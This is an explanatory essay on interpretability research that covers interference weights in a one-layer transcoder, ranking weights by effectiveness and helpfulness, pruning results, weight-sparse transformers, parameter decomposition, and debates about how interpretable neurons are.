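A feature that covers several languages could easily have such weights. Suppose it responds to word endings in both French and Spanish, and raises the score of the French word "des". Because the feature has only one weight to "des", it raises the score in both languages, which improves predictions in French text and worsens them in Spanish text. If the harm is greater, the weight counts as harmful overall. Replacing the feature with one for each language would separate the useful connection from the harmful one, while ablating the weight would remove both.

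This hypothetical example shows why a reader shouldn't treat all harmful weights alike. A harmful weight with low effectiveness is probably noise that the reader can ignore, but one with high effectiveness may be a sign that the feature combines things the model should treat differently.

### A newline feature that depends on inhibition

The last example concerns weights that lead into a feature. Like the QK weights that direct attention, these weights are generally less effective and less helpful than weights onto logits, but Turner and colleagues find the same patterns among them.

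Feature 1254 activates strongly only on newline tokens and much more weakly on some other whitespace. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations, such as lists of class members in Java, TypeScript and C# programs. When active, it predicts another newline or more whitespace.

The weights into the feature seem to contradict this behaviour. The largest positive weights on the direct path come from positions in the text, as if the feature depended on how far into the document a token is. The newline token has only a weak positive weight. The other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights, although the feature sometimes activates on them.

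The position weights are misleading because position information also reaches the feature by a second route, through attention, which moves position vectors from earlier tokens. Turner and colleagues measured the contributions from both routes at every position in 271 texts: the 31 in which the feature was most active, 120 others in which it was active and 120 chosen at random. The two contributions nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average, with an $r^2$ of 0.912.

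Based on these figures, the sum of the two contributions varies less than a third as much as either one alone, and it supplies at most about 30% of the input the feature needs to activate. Position therefore acts much like a constant. The cancellation may arise because neighbouring positions have similar sine and cosine patterns, so a head that attends to nearby text moves almost the same position information that the current token already has.

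Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness brings up the negative weights from whitespace tokens and the weight from the newline. The only other input is what attention brings from the tokens themselves. Newlines and other whitespace attend to similar tokens in code, such as "public" and ");", and so receive similar input from attention. The negative direct weights mean that a space or tab needs much more of this input than a newline does. Some invented numbers show the effect, if the feature activates when its total input exceeds 1:

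| Current token and context | Input from attention | Direct weight | Total | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline in a declaration block | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Active |
| Space in a declaration block | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Inactive |
| Newline in ordinary prose | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Inactive |

Attention therefore provides the evidence that the text is code of the right kind, and the direct path prevents most whitespace other than newlines from activating the feature. A list of the largest positive weights would not show this, because the negative weights account for most of the distinction between tokens.

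Effectiveness captures this inhibition, which the simple linear estimate would have missed when the feature is inactive, as in the second row of the table.

But the scores don't measure the cancellation itself. Ablating one direct position weight leaves the opposing input from attention in place, so the measured effect can be larger than position's real influence. Each position also occurs only once in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a single position weight has few chances to affect the average, and its low rank doesn't show that all 1,024 position weights together are unimportant. Turner and colleagues had to add the direct input and the input from attention to establish that.

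*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar cancellation between layers. In a four-layer transformer, six attention heads in the third layer remove most of what one head in the first layer writes to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect on the prediction by multiplying its output by the unembedding. By this method, the later heads cancel about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

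They also found prompts on which the first head seemed to help choose the answer. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". The head's output appeared to favour "bottom" over "top", but it did so just as much when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose between the two words. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on varied prompts with different correct answers, and changing its input to see whether the prediction changes.

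### Rules for reading a list of weights

Large weights are worth examining, but a claim about what the model has learned also needs a second measurement. Anthropic says that sorting weights by effectiveness can help a reader find the important ones, but does not cleanly separate helpful weights from harmful ones. Its examples suggest a more specific procedure.

The reader should start by comparing the weights' order by size with their order by effectiveness. If the two largely agree, as they do for the Chinese feature, the raw weights are probably safe to read. If they disagree, the weights that drop furthest in the order by effectiveness are the most likely to be interference. The reader should then calculate helpfulness for the weights that remain near the top or, if that takes too much computation, for the few that an explanation depends on.

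Negative weights need as much attention as positive ones, especially when they lead into a feature. For example, the tokens that excite feature 1254 don't explain why it is usually inactive on spaces.

Before explaining any large weight, the reader should also add up what the same kind of source contributes through all routes. In the one-layer model, these are the direct path and the four attention heads.

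The sign and size of a weight onto a logit also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so adding 1 to all the weights from "IN" would leave every prediction unchanged. But it would change the scores. A weight of 0.1 would become 1.1, making it 121 times as effective by the formula. Subtracting each source's average weight from its weights before scoring them would make lists from different sources easier to compare.

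### How much four examples can support

The weight from "IN" to "utions" proves that the largest weight from a token can be harmful, and the Chinese feature proves that large weights are sometimes the right ones to read. But four examples are too few to show how often either happens.

Turner and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate particular lessons. They also published a gallery of 21 features, including the three described here, to give a "loose sense" of how well filtering works. These are about 0.5% of the transcoder's 4,096 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that interpretability papers often report results on carefully selected examples. A random sample of features, with explanations written before anyone looked at the helpfulness scores, would better show how reliable the procedure is.

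A reader can also turn an explanation into a prediction and test it on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do this automatically for single parameters. They ablate a parameter, give a language model the passages where the predictions change most, and ask it to write a short program that identifies when the parameter matters. They then restore the parameter only where the program's condition holds, and measure how much of the lost performance returns:

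$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, if ablation raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010 and restoring the parameter only where the condition holds lowers it to 3.002, the recovery is 0.8. An explanation passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the parameter everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25. The condition must also be false at least half the time, which excludes overly broad explanations.

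The same test could work for feature 1254. If the explanation of this feature is right, the negative weight from a space matters mainly inside declaration blocks, where attention would otherwise activate the feature. A researcher could ablate the weight everywhere, restore it only on spaces that follow tokens such as "public", and see whether the loss returns to nearly its original value.

Explanations often fail such tests. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters, 12.0% of the sampled parameters had an explanation that passed on the text used to write it. 5.0% had one that passed on a new sample of text, and only 0.4% had one that passed reliably across ten new samples. In a model whose designers had forced about 99% of its parameters to be zero, the figures for the remaining parameters were 37.3%, 35.3% and 15.0%.

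These rates don't transfer directly to Anthropic's model, because a token has a clear meaning, while the units at each end of an ordinary parameter may not. Still, the fall from 12.0% to 0.4% shows how easily an explanation can fit the examples that inspired it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that parameters with very small effects can pass by accident, because numerical noise dominates when ablation changes the loss by less than about one millionth of a nat. At most about 2% of Anthropic's virtual weights can have an average effect larger than that, based on the totals in its random sample. The test would therefore be practical only for the most important weights, unless researchers measured the loss much more precisely.

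Reading a feature through its direct weights to the logits is also less informative in deeper models, where much of its effect passes through later features. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that feature, and scored the rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

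The model scored 0.457 (lower is better) when given only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens with the largest direct weights barely improved the score, to 0.446. Adding instead the later features that each feature connects to, ranked by target-weighted attribution, improved it to 0.381. These differences are tentative because there were only ten groups, but they suggest that output tokens, which make the Chinese feature so easy to understand, may be much less useful for understanding a feature midway through a large model.

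## Removing weights and counting what is left

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues also tested how common interference is in the whole model. They sampled weights from all six families and measured how many they could remove before the predictions got worse.

### Where the harmful weights are

The researchers first measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over 1 billion tokens. They spread the sample evenly over the logarithm of the effectiveness rank, because an ordinary random sample of this size would include only about 11 of the most effective 1% of weights and probably none of the top 10,000.

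Each family's weights fall into three ranges of effectiveness. The least effective weights have almost no effect on the loss. The moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful ones. In the top range, all the sampled weights are helpful, and the most effective of them is at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in its family's sample. When the researchers plotted helpfulness against the size of the weights instead, a similar gap appeared in only some families.

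Turner and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, which strongly favors correcting the most influential weights but does little to correct weights that barely affect the output. Part of the pattern also follows from the definitions. For a weight onto a logit, helpfulness is the average KL divergence plus a term that depends on the model's errors, so a highly effective weight has a large positive first term. It can be harmful only if the model's predictions are badly wrong where the weight acts, and training would usually have reduced such large errors.

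The sample averages fewer than 200 weights per family, so it can't rule out exceptions. If 30 of a family's sampled weights were in the top range and all 30 were helpful, up to about 10% of the weights in that range could still be harmful.

### Removing the least effective weights

To find out how many weights the model needs, the researchers removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The original model has about 2.9 million parameters, which gives a standard of comparison for the number of weights left:

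| Density | Weights left | Multiple of original parameters | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63 | 0.000146 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.0107 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.0702 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 1.1 | Severe damage |

With 30% of the virtual weights left, the correct token typically loses about 1% of its probability, and with 15% left it loses about 7%. The larger loss is about 0.07 nats, or 1.4% of the 4.94 nats by which the full model improves on a uniform guess. But when the number of virtual weights falls to roughly the number of original parameters, the model predicts much worse.

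These results may slightly overstate how well the surviving weights perform on their own. If the correction for the transcoder's errors stays in place during pruning, some of the pruned model's performance comes from a part of the network that no virtual weight describes.

Removing the smallest weights first works far worse than removing the least effective first, at every density and in every family, except for negative weights from features to logits, where removing the smallest first works better. This is likely because effectiveness underestimates the damage from removing a strongly negative weight. Suppose such a weight contributes −10 to the logit of a token whose probability is one in a million. Its effectiveness is 0.00005, but the exact divergence after removing it is about 0.022, more than 400 times as large, because the token's probability rises to about 2%. Feature activations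 can be well above 1, unlike the activity of tokens or attention, so such large contributions are most likely in the Features→Logits family.

Size is also a poor guide in much larger models. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared ways of removing ordinary parameters from openly available language models. When they removed the smallest half of the weights in most of Llama 3.1 8B's matrices, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 5.84 to 150.9. It rose only to 8.76 when they removed the same share using Wanda, an existing method that scores each weight by its size times the typical activity of its input. The difference was smaller in Llama 2 13B, where perplexity rose from 4.57 to 6.37 when weights were removed by size and to 5.47 with Wanda. Like Wanda, effectiveness takes the activity of the source into account.

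### Why single effects do not add up

The scores describe what happens when one weight is missing, but at 15% density about 282 million are missing at once. The effectiveness cut-offs that Turner and colleagues give for the three densities make it possible to compare the two. The cut-offs are $9.1 \times 10^{-12}$ nats at 55% density, $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ at 30% and $8.0 \times 10^{-10}$ at 15%. Leaving out weights with no effect, the combined effectiveness of everything removed by 15% density is therefore at most

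$$133\text{M} \times 9.1 \times 10^{-12} + 83\text{M} \times 1.3 \times 10^{-10} + 50\text{M} \times 8.0 \times 10^{-10} \approx 0.052$$

This assumes that every removed weight was exactly at its cut-off. If effectiveness rises smoothly between the cut-offs, the total is closer to 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by 0.070 nats. The comparison is imperfect because effectiveness estimates the change in the output, and the loss can change by more or less than that. Still, we would expect such a gap if many of the removed weights had been supporting one another.

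*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction between two connections as the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone:

$$I(1,2) = \Delta L_{\{1,2\}} - \Delta L_{\{1\}} - \Delta L_{\{2\}}$$

Small interactions between pairs of weights can add up to a large effect when many weights are removed together. Suppose the model correctly gives a token a probability of 0.2, and 100 active weights each add 0.01 to the token's logit. Removing one of them raises the loss by 0.000008 nats, so the 100 separate effects add up to 0.0008. Removing all 100 together lowers the logit by 1 and raises the loss by 0.065, about 80 times as much. Weights that push the logit in opposite directions would instead cancel.

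The general formula for removing a set $A$ of weights, up to second order, has three sums. Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $w_i$, and $H_{ij}$ is its second derivative with respect to $w_i$ and $w_j$:

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{i \in A} g_i w_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in A} H_{ii} w_i^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_{\substack{i,j \in A \\ i \neq j}} H_{ij} w_i w_j$$

A score for a single weight can account for at most the first two sums. The third sum depends on which other weights have been removed, and at 15% density it includes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ pairs.

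The third sum can be positive or negative. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses single-weight scores to choose 1,000 parameters to remove from a language model. It notes that two weights with low scores can have a large joint effect, while two with high scores may be partly redundant. Interactions matter most when few weights remain. According to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), ignoring them drastically reduces the performance of very sparse networks.

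### How many weights are helpful

Measuring every weight's helpfulness takes too much computation, so ranking by helpfulness is impractical, even though it might seem better than ranking by effectiveness. Turner and colleagues instead estimated the number of helpful weights from their random sample of 7,765.

In this sample, 47.6% of the weights have positive average helpfulness and 12.7% have no effect, which leaves about 40% that are harmful. Scaling the helpful share up to the whole model gives about 158 million helpful weights. Tens of percent of the weights are still helpful when counting only those whose confidence interval excludes zero. Keeping every helpful weight therefore cannot produce a much sparser model than effectiveness already does.

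This strict count probably includes many accidental weights. If accidental weights are helpful as often as harmful, and all the harmful ones are accidental, then about 40% of the model's weights are helpful by accident. That would leave about 8%, or 26 million weights, that are helpful for some other reason, which is still nine times the original parameter count.

The benefit is also unevenly distributed. About 8 million weights, or 2.43% of the total, provide 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and about 45 million, or 13.6%, provide 99%. The 2.43% estimate depends on only about 190 weights in the sample. The true share may be even lower, because the most helpful weights are too rare for a sample of this size to include many.

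The effectiveness scores, which cover every weight, are similarly concentrated. They add up to 5.21 nats. The weights removed to reach 15% density account for at most 0.052 nats of this, so the remaining 15% have at least 99% of the total effectiveness.

How much of the weights' benefit a description can leave out depends on its purpose. The sample implies that all the helpful weights together contribute about 6.1 nats, if their separate effects are added. Leaving out 10% of that would lose about 0.6 nats, or roughly an eighth of what the model has learned. This may be acceptable to someone who wants an outline of the model's main mechanisms.

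It is less acceptable to someone who wants to know everything the model might do, because average helpfulness favours common patterns. For example, a weight that saves 5 nats whenever the model completes a word that occurs once in a billion tokens has an average helpfulness of only $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats. The weights that raise the total from 90% to 99% average about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats, so the rare word's weight would not be among the top 2.43%, even though the model relies on it to complete that word.

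### Would a better ranking leave far fewer weights?

Turner and colleagues suspect that "no saliency scheme will perform much better" than effectiveness, and the 99% figure gives this some support. If the weights' effects were additive, removing the weights that contribute the last 1% of positive helpfulness would raise the loss by about 0.06 nats at 13.6% density. Pruning by effectiveness raises it by 0.07 nats at 15% density, so it already keeps the useful weights about as well as pruning by helpfulness would.

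However, this comparison leaves out how much the loss might fall if the harmful weights were removed, and ranking by effectiveness keeps many of them. The sample implies that the harmful weights together add about 0.48 nats to the model's loss. If removing them really lowered the loss by that much, a model with only the most helpful 13.6% of the weights would have a loss about 0.42 nats lower than the full model's. With only the most helpful 2.43%, the loss would be just 0.14 nats or so higher than the full model's. Both results would be far better than any from ranking by effectiveness.

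These figures are probably too optimistic, because they rely on adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, tested a similar idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one network, about 35% of the first layer's weights each lowered the loss when removed alone. In a similar network, removing the 2 most harmful of the layer's 200 weights together lowered the loss throughout training. Removing the 10 most harmful lowered it early in training but raised it later, sometimes by more than removing 10 at random.

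Evci also removed 160 of the 200 weights at once. Removing the weights with the smallest effects, whether helpful or harmful, worked better than removing the most harmful first. The suggested reason is that weights with little effect on the loss also interact little with one another. This supports ranking weights by effectiveness rather than helpfulness when removing many of them, although ranking by size worked best in Evci's network.

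By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that removing the most harmful weights together improved their toy model. Researchers could test this directly in the one-layer language model. They could use the exact formula for helpfulness to find all the harmful weights among the 122 million that end at a logit, remove them together and measure the loss on new text.

Methods that choose weights as a group could also do better than any fixed ranking. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) start with a set of weights to remove and repeatedly swap some of them for weights outside the set, looking for removals whose effects cancel. Their method outperformed others at high sparsity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a method that learns which connections matter for a task. In GPT-2, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour as well as those found by methods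 that score or test connections separately, with less than half as many connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also concludes that choosing connections jointly tends to work better than heuristic methods.

A circuit for one task is much smaller than a description of a whole model, so the saving may not carry over. If it did, density would fall from 15% to 7.5%, which is still about 25 million weights. A simpler improvement would be to remove the weights in stages and recalculate the effectiveness scores after each stage. The new scores would account for the weights already removed, and each recalculation needs only one more pass through the text.

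It might be possible to remove more weights by adjusting the ones that remain. In Llama 3.1 8B with 65% of the weights removed, Kong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 36.48 with Wanda, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and 14.51 with SparseGPT, which adjusts them to compensate. The virtual weights would be easy to adjust, since each is a separate number once the model has been written out. But the adjusted weights might describe a different network that makes similar predictions, when the purpose was to understand the original one.

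The researchers' pessimism is therefore well founded for rules that score each weight once and leave the remaining weights unchanged, provided the pruned model must keep nearly all of its performance. They have not ruled out that choosing weights as a group could leave a much smaller set. But even the optimistic figure of 2.43% leaves 8 million weights in a single-layer model. At ten seconds per weight, one person would need about 11 years of full-time work to read them.

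## Looking for units in which fewer weights matter

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues blame their choice of units for the large number of weights that survive pruning. They described the model in terms of tokens, positions, features and logits, but the number of weights a computation needs can depend on the set of units, or basis, used to describe it. They suggest that the model may, for example, sort tokens by language or part of speech, and that its rules may look much simpler in those terms.

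Changing the units could greatly reduce the number of weights. Suppose half of the 4,096 tokens are English and half are French, and every token raises the score of every token in its own language by the same amount. Describing this rule token by token takes 2 × 2,048² weights, or about 8.4 million. Placing one unit for each language between the tokens and the logits reduces this to 8,192 weights, with 4,096 going into the two units and 4,096 coming out. The rule fits exactly into two dimensions, so none of the 8.4 million weights is interference, and a method that only removes interference could not find the shorter description.

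A useful basis needs understandable units with few connections between them, and it has to describe the network that someone wants to understand. A low count of weights is not enough. In the basis formed by the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, the direct path takes only about 2.1 million numbers, but nobody can interpret them because the individual dimensions have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's output unchanged. Turner and colleagues think their scores could help researchers recognise a useful basis, since nearly all of the virtual weights in such a basis would be ineffective or harmful.

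### Training the network to have few weights

The most direct approach is to train a network with few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, starting with all the weights and gradually lowering the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, including in the token embeddings. Choosing weights by size is risky in a finished model, but here the remaining weights continue to train and can adapt.

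This approach does remove interference. In such a model, one neuron can have a nonzero virtual weight to another only if it writes to a residual dimension that the other reads. If the residual stream has 2,000 dimensions, and each neuron writes to two of them and reads from two, chosen at random, only about 0.2% of pairs share a dimension. Every other pair has a virtual weight of exactly zero. In an ordinary model, nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

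To find out whether the sparse models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average activity. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights inside it. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss on the Python training data.

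The circuit for closing strings has only nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges in total, so a reader could hope to find this circuit by following the weights, without starting from a task.

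A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Because the average falls as the list gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this error, not just the circuit, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

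For a fixed total number of parameters, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, partly because there are more places to put those weights. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even in these simple models, each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

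Studying a sparse model also explains only that model. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it and connected the two with "bridges". Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. Training pushes the two models to reproduce the dense model's outputs even when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. The results are preliminary. The dense model's signals would still overlap, so the encoder would have to separate them, and any mistakes it made would not appear in the sparse model's circuits.

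### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

Researchers can also limit the connections in their description of a network instead of in the network itself. Turner and colleagues point to cross-layer transcoders that mask the virtual weights between features during training, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Masking addresses interference directly without changing the original model and, like ablation, isn't subject to the limit on rank.

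However, the original model still has the connections that the mask leaves out. If they affect the model's activations, the masked transcoder must either reproduce the effect some other way or leave it in its error. Leaving out ineffective connections does no harm, but a mask chosen to simplify the description could also leave out connections that matter.

According to Turner and colleagues, Drori found a related problem when repeating OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models. The circuits were small and readable but could be unfaithful to what the model computes. Drori therefore warns against judging a method only by how small its circuits are at a given loss.

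This could happen in one of OpenAI's tasks, where the model has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. The test programs differ only in the line that creates the variable. Suppose the model also uses a second clue, the operations already applied to the variable. This clue doesn't help on the test programs, so the search for the smallest circuit would discard the neurons that detect it. The remaining circuit would pass the test, and removing it from the model would ruin the model's performance on the test. But the circuit and the model could give different answers on programs where the second clue matters.

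Gao and colleagues checked that removing their circuits severely damages performance on the tasks. Their prediction about long lists is better evidence because it concerned the complete model on inputs the search had not used, but it covers only one circuit.

### Splitting the parameters into components

Parameter decomposition splits the parameters of an ordinary trained network into simple pieces that add up to the original. In an early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, each piece had as many numbers as the entire network, so storing a thousand pieces took a thousand times the memory of the model. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition made the pieces much smaller by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices. It tested which pieces the network needed by removing random combinations of the others.

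Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version of this method to a small language model. They call it adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. It writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ from its input and writes the direction $u_c$ to its output. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that overlap.

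A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance $g_c$ is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent partly or completely without changing the output. To test this, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between its importance and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Training lowers the importance values as far as it can while keeping the output close to the original for every permitted choice of $m_c$. If two subcomponents cancel each other, VPD counts both as important, because removing either one alone would change the output.

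No program can try every combination of multipliers, so the result depends on which ones are tested. Suppose 5,000 unimportant subcomponents each add 0.01 to a logit and another 5,000 each subtract 0.01. If each multiplier is a random number between 0 and 1, the contributions nearly cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.3. Keeping all the positive contributions and removing all the negative ones would raise the logit by 50. VPD therefore tries random combinations and also uses gradient ascent to look for the most damaging ones.

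Braun and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 turned out to be in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token. They measured the loss with different subcomponents switched on, leaving out the remainder $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of the original model's training that would have been enough to reach the same loss:

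| Subcomponents switched on | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents that VPD labels unnecessary still help together, since removing them completely hurts the model's performance more than removing them partly. The one-layer model's weights are similar in that many small effects add up to a larger one.

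The adversarial tests are more worrying. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the output had little in common with the original. Braun and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack. Still, the result is consistent with thousands of supposedly idle subcomponents having small stray effects that normally cancel. It could also mean that the decomposition put some boundaries in the wrong places.

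When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same. Larger transcoders, by contrast, tend to split features into narrower ones. The one-layer model has 331 million virtual weights partly because Anthropic chose to use 4,096 features, and more features would have produced more weights. If the number of subcomponents VPD uses depends mainly on the network, a count of the connections between them would be a better measure of the network itself.

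VPD also beat transcoders at reproducing the model using few active units when the researchers trained each method in its usual way. This advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on the same objective, although VPD still performed more consistently across tests.

Subcomponents could also replace attention heads as units, which would help if the one-layer model's four heads are polysemantic, as Turner and colleagues suspect. In one layer of the larger model, a single pair of subcomponents directs attention in several heads to recent tokens. When Braun and colleagues removed one member of the pair, this attention fell sharply, but removing other subcomponents of the same type made little difference.

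Some interference between the units remains. Turner and colleagues note that subcomponents have virtual weights too. If an earlier subcomponent writes $u_c$ to the residual stream and a later one reads $v_d$ from it, the weight between them is the dot product $v_d \cdot u_c$. Thousands of subcomponents share 768 dimensions, so many of these products will be nonzero by accident.

Braun and colleagues found a subcomponent that often makes no difference even when it is active. It responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". After "she" or "they", it is just as active but has almost no effect, because it directs attention only if certain other subcomponents are active earlier in the text. VPD's importance values can identify such cases one token at a time, but they do not show which of the fixed connections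 between subcomponents are interference across all texts. A global description would therefore still need scores such as effectiveness and helpfulness.

VPD also left out the embedding and unembedding. The larger model has about 65 tokens per residual dimension, compared with 16 in Anthropic's model. Its direct path has about 2.5 billion token-to-logit weights, and it uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. Apart from normalisation, the direct weight from "Barack" to "Obama" must therefore equal the weight from "Obama" to "Barack", although "Obama" is more likely to follow "Barack" than the other way round.

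### Going back to neurons

If neurons are already good units, researchers do not need to train a decomposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, for example by choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and froze the others at their average activity.

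Their measure of success, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that the circuit preserves. Let $m$ be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that all the units are frozen. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything frozen and 3.6 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9.

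Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are because researchers had measured the MLP's output, where the second MLP matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the activations before this matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then switched to a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, which also needs only one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and the autoencoder's features no longer had an advantage.

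The method takes little compute and has no reconstruction error. But each circuit covers one narrow task, and its size is measured in neurons instead of connections. Two hundred neurons can have up to 19,900 connections between them, and the experiment does not show how many of those matter.

Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that superposition was always the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model where he and Olah had found some of the best-known examples. They had interpreted one circuit as spreading a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the model with an improved architecture, keeping the data and network size the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to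 interpret, but 99–100% are in the new version.

He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. The neurons did not become more mixed, as would be expected if small networks had to pack unrelated concepts together.

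Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise when a neuron's role spreads to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

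His colleague Tigges and others tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons. With these descriptions, another model could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. When it used the descriptions to simulate strongly active neurons token by token, the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing those neurons.

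Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron raises the score of "John" in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

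Whether the "John" neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies several tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. One is whether the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, and another is whether it plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron seems to fail the first and pass the second. Part of the dispute about how many neurons are clean is therefore about what to measure.

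### How well the claims about neurons hold up

Other researchers soon questioned Cammarata's optimism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's claim is mostly about how much work remains and could be true even if every neuron had a clear role.

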